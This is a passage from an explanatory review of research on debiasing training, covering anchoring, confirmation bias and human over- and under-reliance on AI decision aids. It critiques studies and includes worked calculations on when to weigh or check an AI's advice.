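| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

If individual changes follow a normal curve, a figure of 0.63 or 0.66 means that about three-quarters of people were less prone to anchoring 12 weeks after the training than before it, compared with the half expected by chance. That is a respectable result for one short session, and much of the initial improvement lasted the full 12 weeks.

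The game did no better than the video against anchoring, even though it took twice as long and added practice and feedback. It did better against most of the other biases, and Morewedge and colleagues suggest that practice and feedback explain its overall advantage. So it is not clear that practice helps against anchoring, though there is fairly good evidence that it helps people check an automated aid's diagnoses.

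Knowledge of the biases faded faster than the improvement in judgement. On a 100-point test of recognising biases, the video group's score rose from 39 to 74, then fell to 52 at 12 weeks, while the game group's rose from 36 to 63, then fell to 51. An employer who quizzed staff three months after the course might therefore underestimate how much of the improvement in judgement remained.

### How far to trust the anchoring result

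In the systematic review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) dismiss the anchoring result as meaningless. They argue that the anchoring questions were too weakly related to each other to measure one thing. The questions' internal consistency was between 0.52 and 0.62. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people who do badly on one question tend to do badly on the others. Morewedge and colleagues describe the scale as reliable, but they had aimed for at least 0.7 when they selected questions for their other experiment.

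The test was inconsistent, but its results still have some meaning. Inconsistency adds noise to individual scores, which makes an average improvement harder to detect but doesn't usually create one, and anchoring fell in both groups on both occasions. However, the inconsistency leaves it unclear which kind of anchoring improved. The questions mixed anchors that people generated themselves with anchors that the researchers supplied, and relevant numbers with irrelevant ones. An AI's suggestion is a supplied and relevant number, and improvement on that kind of question might have been larger or smaller than the average.

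The lack of an untrained group is a more serious problem. Everyone received either the game or the video, so part of the improvement may have come from taking the test again. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, these people were less biased than they had been just after watching it. They improved less than people who played the training games, so retesting probably doesn't explain the whole effect of training. But Rhodes and colleagues combined anchoring with four other biases in one score, so the effect on anchoring alone is unknown.

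Other experiments are inconclusive. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game*, an experiment by Lee and colleagues, compared a game, a slideshow and the two combined. Its abstract describes the game and the slideshow as effective against cognitive biases, but according to Korteling and colleagues, only the two combined reduced anchoring.

Aczel and colleagues tested two lessons. One defined ten biases and explained how to counter them, and the other taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, neither lesson had significantly reduced any individual bias, including anchoring. The study had only 154 participants, divided among the lessons and an untrained group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

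It seems more likely than not that an hour or so of training reduces anchoring on questions like those in the course, but the evidence is not good enough to say by how much.

### Listing reasons why the anchor may be wrong

The most specific technique for resisting an anchor is "consider the opposite", in which a person lists reasons why the first number may be wrong. It rests on the theory that an anchor makes people think of reasons that support it. A buyer who sees a used car priced at £9,000 thinks of the low mileage and the new tyres, and those features then dominate her valuation. If she asks herself why £9,000 might be too much, she also thinks of the rust and the missing service history.

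Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that the consider-the-opposite technique, in which people look for reasons the anchor might be wrong, reduced anchoring, including among experts in a realistic setting. In Adame's 2016 test of the technique, instructions that encouraged mental effort also led people to adjust further from the anchor. A quick version reduced anchoring in a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, though the benefit seemed to depend on the context.

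These results make the technique promising as a prompt, but they don't show whether it works as training. A prompt reaches people as they are making an estimate, while trained people have to notice the anchor and remember the technique without being reminded.

Welsh, Begg and Bratvold (2007), in *Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments*, also object that the technique assumes the person giving the instruction already knows the true answer, and so knows which way the anchor misleads. Nobody knows the true answer for an untapped oil field. Likewise, nobody knows whether an AI's estimate is too high or too low. A user could list reasons in both directions, but she would need to know the subject well enough to think of good ones.

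Their own experiment tested people who lacked that knowledge. They gave 51 final-year petroleum engineering students three hours of lectures on decision-making, biases and ways to counter them, copying the format of the awareness courses that consultants sell to oil companies. The students answered questions about the industry before and after the lectures.

Welsh and colleagues asked students whether the world's proved oil reserves were above or below either 573.9 or 1,721.6 billion barrels, then asked them to estimate the figure. The answer the researchers had found was 1,147.7 billion, halfway between the two anchors. Students did the task before and after lectures that taught them to move their estimates further from the anchor. Among the 44 who gave valid answers both times, the training had no significant effect on anchoring. Students who saw the low anchor relied on it less after the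 lectures and became more accurate, while those who saw the high anchor relied on it more and became less accurate.

Students did become less overconfident. For each of ten quantities, they gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the true value, so well-calibrated students would have been right about eight times. The average number of correct ranges rose from 2.6 before the lectures to 4.7 afterwards. There was no untrained group, but the difference between the two biases makes sense because anyone can widen a range, while correcting for an anchor requires some idea of the true value.

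Welsh and colleagues also found that students who stayed closest to the anchor gave the most accurate estimates, with a correlation of 0.98 before training. A few wild guesses are enough to produce such a correlation. Both anchors were within 574 billion barrels of the right answer, while some students guessed several thousand billion, and a guess of 8,000 billion is far from both the anchor and the truth. Still, a person who knows little about the subject may do worse by moving away from a reasonable number than by accepting it.

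### A decision that students did not know was a test

People know they are being tested even in a 12-week follow-up, and questions like those in the course may remind them of what they learned, a reminder they wouldn't get at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore hid their test in ordinary coursework. They gave graduate students in three professional programmes a single session of the game against confirmation bias. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their courses, without being told it was connected to the training.

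In the case, a racing team had to decide whether to enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the payoffs push readers towards racing, while a careful look at the accompanying data shows that the engine is almost certain to fail, so students who looked mainly for reasons to race would choose badly.

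Because of scheduling, some of the 290 students trained before they solved the case and others afterwards, so the later group served as an untrained comparison. Trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, according to the abstract as quoted on a psychology blog (Bownds, 2019). Korteling and colleagues give the figure as 19%. Both could be right if 29% is the relative reduction and 19 is the difference in percentage points. The share who chose to race would then be about 66% among untrained students and 47% among trained students.

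Either figure would be a worthwhile improvement from one session, and the effect appeared up to 52 days after training. The 19% figure compares how often two groups chose badly. Korteling and colleagues call the effect marginal because they misread that figure as the share of students who showed any transfer.

The students' written explanations suggest how the training worked. According to *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, the accepted version of the article, trained students looked less for evidence in favour of the option they were already considering (confirmatory hypothesis testing), which seems to explain their better decisions. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students only learned a trick for testing hypotheses and did not become less biased in general. That might still be enough for an employer if staff used the trick in the right situations.

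The same habit could plausibly help people who use a decision aid. An aid's diagnosis is a hypothesis, and someone who has learned to look for evidence against hypotheses might check the readings that could prove it wrong. But the students had no aid, and the experiment tested confirmation bias, not anchoring. Students who trained before the case might also have differed from those who trained afterwards, because scheduling, not random assignment, determined who trained first. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, work experience and test scores, which makes differences between the groups a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

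It is also a single result, as the researchers acknowledge in an article on PsyPost, a psychology news site. They call the study a field experiment, but it took place in a university course. The students did not have to live with the consequences of their decision, and they had the relevant data in front of them, whereas people at work often have to find it first.

### What the wider research adds on lasting effects

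Korteling and colleagues looked for experiments that tested debiasing training after at least two weeks (retention) or tested whether it changed real behaviour in a different, realistic setting (transfer). Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified. All 12 measured retention, but only the one by Sellier and colleagues met the criterion for transfer. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

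They applied a strict standard for transfer, excluding experiments that gave people new questions of a similar kind or asked them how they would behave. This seems right for a review meant to inform practice, because people may recognise a bias in a questionnaire and miss it in a meeting. They also discounted answers collected by Aczel and colleagues, who asked participants whether they remembered deciding something differently because of the training. As many as 58% of one group said yes, but people who have taken a course may say so because they expect it to have changed them.

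The record on retention is better. In most of the experiments, some benefit remained after 8 or 12 weeks, and playing a game twice usually helped more than playing it once. No follow-up lasted longer than 12 weeks, though, and Korteling and colleagues want experiments that last at least a year. Eleven of the 12 studies tested games or videos, often the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the training had varied more. Unsuccessful experiments may also have gone unpublished.

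One of Morewedge and colleagues' findings illustrates why evidence of transfer needs an untrained comparison group. Their game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers tested them on six. Eight weeks later, the standardised improvement was 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. They interpret this as evidence that the training generalised. But it is odd for a lesson to work better on untaught material, and experience with the tests could explain part of the improvement on both sets.

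Korteling and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for pessimism. They think many biases come from the way the brain stores and combines information. Once a person has taken in a number, she cannot delete it, so it will affect her later judgements to some extent. Training may still help people correct for an anchor, but they would have to make the correction each time.

### Anchoring on an AI's estimate

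*Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment on pathologists working with AI, measured automation bias and anchoring separately. Twenty-eight pathology specialists, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

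The researchers counted automation bias when a specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, but her second was on the wrong side after an AI prediction that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, correct advice led a specialist to correct a wrong answer. By this measure, the AI was associated with more harmful changes than helpful ones, but it reduced the average error in the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

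The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It divides the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates, but a specialist could make this error only when she was right at first and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. But some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without an AI, since a specialist's estimate for a difficult image can vary from one look to the next.

To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how far each specialist's second estimate had moved from her first towards the AI's. The average was 0.51 on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). A statistical model predicting the second estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets these figures as a moderate anchoring effect.

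That conclusion is not secure, because specialists who ignored the AI completely could have produced much the same numbers. Suppose the true figure for an image is 40% and the AI predicts 50%. A specialist who never looks at the prediction estimates 36% in the first round and 44% in the second. The weight-of-advice formula divides the 8 points she moved by the 14 points between her first estimate and the AI's prediction, which gives her a weight of 0.57, although she only made two imperfect estimates of the same image.

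If the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's prediction were all equally accurate, with unrelated errors, then on average the second estimate would be as close to the AI's prediction as to the first estimate. The movement score would then average 0.5 even if the AI's prediction had no influence on the second estimate. Hurried estimates are also less consistent, which by itself could explain why the score rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

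The AI probably influenced the specialists, since their accuracy improved and they had no obvious way to learn the right answers between rounds. But the experiment can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary variation between two looks at the same image. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the anchoring index, showing half of the specialists a prediction that was too high for an image and the other half one that was too low. Any reliable difference between the groups' estimates would then have to come from the prediction.

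Even a clear effect of the prediction would not show that the specialists had made a mistake. If a person and an AI make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight on the AI's estimate that gives the most accurate result is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_A$ are the typical sizes of the person's and the AI's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half the size of the person's, it is 0.8, and if they are twice the size, it is 0.2. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is less than they should if the adviser is as good as they are.

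In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins questions the label for a similar reason. He discusses experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which online workers, helped by an AI, predicted whether students would pass a course. To induce anchoring, the researchers first used 15 practice examples to deliberately mislead the workers about how well the AI performed. A worker who then followed the AI's advice may have been anchored or may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the examples.

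An existing anchoring course may not be enough to prepare staff for AI. "Be suspicious of the first number you see" is good advice about an arbitrary number but incomplete advice about a system that is usually right, because staff also need to learn how much weight the system deserves and in which cases it deserves less. A fair test would randomly assign people to take the course or not, then compare the two groups' anchoring indices on high and low AI estimates and, as with AI-literacy training, their accuracy when the AI was right.

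### Evidence from the workplace

The experiments on automation-bias training covered so far used simulators, invented cases or school exercises, so none compared trained and untrained staff's errors at work. Evaluations of teaching about bias often measure only what students learned, not the errors they make in decisions, even simulated ones. *Internalizing cognitive bias*, for example, describes a classroom exercise on anchoring for students of business, law, human resources and public policy, and evaluates it by whether they achieved the learning outcomes.

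The oil industry provides rare evidence spanning decades. Welsh and colleagues write that the industry has known about overconfidence since 1976, and that consultants began offering training in decision-making soon afterwards. Yet in 2002, Hawkins and colleagues noted that fewer than half of the true values fell within the industry's 80% confidence ranges, so awareness had evidently not solved the problem. But nobody knows how many of the people who gave those ranges had taken a course, or how much worse their estimates would have been without one. Consultants have had little reason to publish such comparisons, because they work for clients in confidence.

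A proper workplace trial may be more practical than this lack of evidence suggests. Suppose that, among the clerks who handle 20 cases a day with an aid that is wrong once in 200, untrained clerks follow 40% of its wrong advice and trained ones 20%. The formula used to size the failure-exposure experiment shows that the trial would need about 78 pieces of wrong advice in each group. Each group would therefore need about 15,700 cases, which 20 clerks would handle in about eight weeks. In practice the trial would need to be somewhat larger, because some clerks are more careful than others and each clerk's cases are not independent.

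It is harder to find out which advice was wrong. An office that processes invoices could have an auditor recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the aid's recommendations, but with only one error in 200 cases, the sample would have to be large.

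## Can the training backfire?

Training can backfire by making people reject good advice, and at least one experiment suggests that it has. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, a short text about ChatGPT reduced students' acceptance of correct solutions more than of wrong ones. Training might also make people spend more time checking than the checks are worth, and an exercise that plants mistakes without pointing them out might teach people to repeat them. The evidence for these last two risks comes from theory and from an experiment on AI assistance, not from trials of training.

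### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance can be as serious as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

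*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Counting how often people agree with an aid doesn't measure this. Suppose an aid is wrong on 10 cases in 100, and staff follow it on 92 cases before training and 89 afterwards. They may have caught three more of its mistakes or rejected three more of its good suggestions. To show which, a study has to report how often staff followed correct and incorrect advice separately.

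An employer also has to weight the two figures by how often each situation comes up at work. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is wrong. Suppose training lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow by $\Delta_o$ and raises the share of correct advice that they reject by $\Delta_u$. If every rejection of wrong advice prevents an error and every rejection of correct advice causes one, training reduces errors overall only when

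$$p\,\Delta_o > (1-p)\,\Delta_u$$

If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a rise of just 0.4 percentage points in rejecting correct advice would cancel a 20-point fall in following wrong advice. This problem tends to be hard to see in experiments because they use so much wrong advice. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong one time in ten, then for every 100 puzzles the text would have stopped them from accepting about one wrong solution and led them to reject about 16 correct ones. Some of those students would still have reached the right answer alone, so the number of added errors would be smaller.

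Attempts to curb over-reliance by means other than training have had similar results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages and leaving the answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some contexts, people even became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

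Results from the French school workshop suggest that training can avoid this drawback. Clerc and colleagues found that prompt quality had a larger effect on how accurately pupils judged the chatbot's answers among those who had attended the workshop. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the corresponding difference for accepting prompts was not.

Showing trainees a tool's failures also risks making them rely on it too little, because people value a tool less after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid to use an AI tool that generated diagrams. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

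Bidding less is sensible if the errors reflect the aid's reliability, but in a training session the instructor chooses how many errors there are. By the rule of succession used earlier, a beginner who sees two failures in ten cases should expect the aid to fail 25% of the time. If the aid at work fails once in 200 cases, her estimate is 50 times too high. The excess suspicion may fade, since the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study regained much of their trust over 20 correct diagnoses. An instructor could also tell trainees the real failure rate.

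Some staff may already be too sceptical of AI before training. *AI Knows Best* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was right, the tutors gave more wrong answers than the online group in three of the four conditions with AI suggestions. Without suggestions, the groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors probably had trouble using the advice. But the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still erred on more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, so a manager can't tell from seniority alone whether someone relies on AI too much or too little.

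*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's misjudgements of their own competence. The tutorial made no significant difference overall. Appropriate reliance improved among people who had overrated themselves and worsened among those who had underrated themselves, so the tutorial may have helped the first group and harmed the second. However, the same pattern could appear if the tutorial did nothing. Some people who overrated themselves in the first round were just unlucky in it, and some who underrated themselves were lucky, so both groups would tend to score closer to their usual level in the next round.

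### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 18 to 25, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

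On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they appear to include rounds when the AI was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers suggest that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

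This conclusion depends on what counts as a rejection. Correct advice appeared in only about half of the rounds, so if people "rejected" it in 44% or 45% of all rounds, they "rejected" about nine in ten correct recommendations. A rate that high probably includes people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

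The table gives a rough correction. It assumes that half the advice was correct and that people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%.

| Easier rounds with correct AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Switched to the correct answer | 29 | 78 |
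| Kept the wrong answer | 30 (51% of wrong first answers) | 304 (80%) |

By these estimates, cadets also made better use of correct advice. The estimates are crude, partly because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they show that there could be a large difference even when two published percentages are nearly identical. Studies of this kind need to report separately how people responded to correct advice and to wrong advice that contradicted their first answer.

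The experiment is also poorly suited to measuring the harm from under-reliance. The AI was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance, so a participant who ignored all its advice would have been no less accurate on average. Participants could not have known this, because the researchers described the AI only as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the AI or analyst had extensive testing and training (8.5% against 4.6%), but the description made almost no difference to how often members of the public switched.

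None of this shows that training caused the cadets' advantage. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public, and more of them had studied science or engineering (59% against 36%). They were also much better at the task. The public's 52% accuracy during practice was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers to the AI's.

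Kahn and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI, and the difference remained. But they could not adjust for the year of the survey, because every cadet took part in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022. AI tools became far more familiar between those years. In their statistical model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that AI education protected the cadets.

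The cadets' training was also years of military education, not a course on automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this education was the cause, although they conclude that the results suggest training can reduce such biases. West Point could test this by randomly assigning cadets to take a course on AI before or after the aircraft task.

### Checking more than is worthwhile

In most of the research on failure exposure, more checking counts as an improvement. But Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent, because attention is limited and a reliable aid deserves only occasional checks. A guard who patrols a quiet warehouse once an hour will miss most ten-minute break-ins, but he isn't negligent if hourly patrols suit the risk. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking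 and show that people checked less often than that.

Parasuraman and Manzey replied in their 2010 review that the verification score from the spacecraft experiments provides such a standard, so researchers no longer have to infer complacency from a missed failure.

That answers only part of the objection. The score measures how far someone fell short of a complete check, not whether a complete check was worth making. The target is the same whether the aid is wrong once in five cases or once in 5,000, and whether a reading takes a second or an hour. A low score shows that the students didn't fully follow their instruction to cross-check diagnoses, but following it may not have been a good use of their time.

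Whether it was depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. Let $c$ be the time a check takes, $d$ the chance that it catches wrong advice, and $L$ the cost of an error, measured in minutes. Checking every case pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > \frac{c}{p\,d}$$

Suppose 2% of advice is wrong, and a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking 100 cases takes 200 minutes and catches 1.6 errors on average, or one error per 125 minutes. The checks waste time if an error takes less than 125 minutes to fix, but they are clearly worth making if an error means a missed cancer or an engine fire.

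The next table gives the break-even cost of an error for other cases, still assuming that a check catches 80% of errors.

| Share of advice that is wrong | 10-second check | 2-minute check | 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 minute | 12.5 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 2% | 10 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes | 21 hours |
| 0.5% | 42 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 83 hours |

The 20% row matches the spacecraft exercise, in which the aid misdiagnosed two faults out of ten. The bottom row matches a clerk whose aid is wrong once in 200 cases. For her, an error has to be 40 times as harmful to justify the same check. If she keeps checking as she did in the exercise, she may check far too much.

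The same calculation casts doubt on whether the students who checked less were complacent. Suppose a complete check took ten seconds. A student who had seen ten correct diagnoses could reasonably expect 8% of diagnoses to be wrong, so the check would be worthwhile only if an error made her lose more than 150 seconds. For a student who had seen two failures in ten, it would be worthwhile if an error made her lose more than 50 seconds. A failed repair took 60 seconds, and the student then had to find the fault herself. The check was therefore clearly worthwhile for the student who had seen failures, but for the other it depended on how quickly she could find the fault. Both may have been checking about as much as their experience justified, at least if all they could lose was time in a simulator.

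Checks can also do harm. If there is a chance $f$ that a check leads someone to reject correct advice, and this costs as much as following wrong advice, the condition becomes

$$\bigl(p\,d - (1-p)\,f\bigr)\,L > c$$

In the example with a 2-minute check, an $f$ of 1% raises the break-even point from 125 minutes to more than five hours. If $f$ is above about 1.6%, checking every case causes more errors than it prevents, however much time people have. This is a real possibility when the evidence is hard to read, such as a faint shadow on a mammogram.

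Checking selectively takes much less time. If staff can pick out the fifth of cases that contains four-fifths of the errors, the aid is wrong on 8% of those cases, and the time an error must waste before checking is worthwhile falls to 31 minutes. Teaching people where an aid tends to fail could help more than telling them to verify everything. They would still need to check a few of the other cases to find out if the aid has become less reliable.

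*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does include a penalty for monitoring, using a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that people with consistently reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, as complacency would predict. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have had the opposite effect. In this model, unlike in the calculation above, the best checking strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on the penalties the researcher assigns to checking and to missing a failure.

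### Learning the machine's mistakes

People can pick up an aid's mistakes while practising with it. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 86 medical students, using the task with dark and light cells that Vicente and Matute later used to study warnings. The students first had to show that they could apply the diagnostic rule.

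The set-up was much the same, with 60 images labelled by a simulated AI followed by 25 unlabelled ones, but a randomly chosen half of the students worked without the AI throughout. The AI's ten mistakes were all on images with a 40 to 60 split of dark to light cells. Neither group received feedback on its answers in these two phases.

| | Used the AI | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40/60 images, AI on | 35% | 1% |
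| Errors on the 40/60 images, AI off | 26% | 1% |
| Gave evenly split images the label the AI had wrongly used | 76% | 39% |

About three-quarters of the AI's harmful effect remained after the researchers removed the AI. The students also extended its mistake to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never shown them. They seem to have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, even though they already knew the correct one.

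Students who had used the AI also learned something useful from it, but not much. On the other images, they made almost no errors once it was turned off, compared with an error rate of 2% among students who had always worked alone. But across all 20 unaided images that had a right answer, they made about 1.3 errors each, compared with 0.35 for those who had worked alone.

The difference on the 40/60 images is too large to be due to chance, but the published significance tests overstate its precision. They appear to treat each answer as independent, although the answers came from only 43 people in each group. It is also possible that a minority of students adopted the AI's rule completely while others ignored it, which the averages would not show.

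Students who made more of these errors rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a positive attitude to AI makes people more likely to over-rely on it. But the students answered the questionnaire at the end, when anyone who had accepted the AI's wrong labels would naturally think it was accurate. Either way, if a trainer had asked these students whether the session was useful, the most misled students would have given the most positive answers.

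The experiment did not test a training course. Its second phase came straight after the first, so it can't show whether the mistake would last a week. The disease was invented and the students had only a few minutes' practice, whereas a practising doctor has textbooks, colleagues and past patients to correct a false rule. On the other hand, the students could do the task almost perfectly without help, and Vicente and colleagues argue that the danger may be greater in complex work, where an AI's mistakes are harder to notice.

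A simulated exercise without feedback comes close to this set-up. Suppose a hospital has trainees read 60 scans with an AI that is wrong on ten of them, then gives each trainee only a total score. Trainees who catch the AI's mistakes get useful practice, but the rest practise repeating those mistakes and can't tell from the score which readings they got wrong. Students in the spacecraft exercises avoided this problem because they found out when they had made a mistake.

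Vicente and colleagues did not include a group that received feedback, so their experiment can't show whether feedback prevents the carry-over. Feedback is still the obvious precaution. Before trainees return to real cases, the instructor should show them the correct answer to every case with a planted mistake, including those where they didn't notice the mistake.

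## Should employers and regulators rely on training or change the task?

Employers and regulators should not rely on training alone. In a 2026 trial, an on-screen warning signal raised the diagnostic scores of physicians who had already taken an AI course. But other changes to the task have had mixed results, and some seem to make people reject good advice. None of the experiments below compared a course directly with a redesigned task, so they don't show which is the better use of an employer's money.

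Training and task changes also tend to fail in different ways. People may forget their training when they need it, and they can easily click past a reminder that appears with every case.

### Holding people accountable

One way to change the task is to tell people that they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 non-pilots in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

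Clearer goals may explain this result just as well as accountability does. When people handling several tasks are told they will be held accountable for accuracy, they also learn that accuracy comes first. If that is what helped, an employer could get the same benefit simply by stating priorities clearly.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which introduces parallel accountability experiments with students and commercial pilots, notes that accountability had reduced many biases of judgement but that its effect on performance tasks was not yet established. Mosier and colleagues found that accountability made no significant difference to the pilots they tested, though the pilots may already have felt responsible. Kupfer and colleagues also found no significant difference among their recruiters, who were mostly students.

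Accountability could even make people rely more on the aid, because an employee who expects to justify her mistakes may find it easier to defend one that the system also made.

### Deciding or pausing before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Some participants made their own decision first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

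The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates to remove, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, participants also worked with no AI or with an AI whose suggestion and explanation appeared at once.

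| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Designs that forced people to think significantly reduced over-reliance on the first choice, by a quarter. On the complete swap, the share who followed the AI's wrong advice fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI.

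The improvement also seems to have cost people some of the benefit of correct advice. Although they did much better when the AI was wrong, their accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the accuracy of people who saw its suggestion at once must have been about

$$\frac{56 - 0.25 \times 8}{0.75} = 72\%$$

on those meals. The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If those figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where $19p > 5(1-p)$, which means an AI that is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to impose a pause on every case when an aid is usually right.

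Participants' ratings only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' warning that people dislike the designs that work best. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than immediate suggestions, but they did not trust the AI significantly less or become significantly less willing to use the system.

The researchers also conclude that forcing helps most when people enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete swap by 9 points among those people and by 3 among the rest. But on the choice of ingredient to remove, the gains were 21 and 17 points, so both groups benefited.

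The experiment does not show that deciding first is the best of the three methods, because their results did not differ significantly. *Who Goes First?* (2022) supports deciding first more directly, because people in its clinical-imaging experiment relied less on wrong advice when they judged first. Deciding first might also reduce omission errors, because a radiologist would search the whole scan before the aid's marks could draw her attention. Buçinca and colleagues could not test this because their AI always made a suggestion.

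In earlier research on clinical reasoning, measures at the moment of decision reportedly improved diagnosis more than educational strategies did. This is close to the comparison an employer needs, but the research concerned diagnostic errors in general, not specifically errors that follow an AI's advice.

### Showing physicians which advice to doubt

A pause applies to every recommendation alike. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective measure, a nudge, which changes how a choice appears to steer people without restricting them. All 72 participants were physicians with AI training. The trial's registration, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, required at least ten hours of it, including practice in judging a model's output. The trial therefore tests what changing the task adds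 to training.

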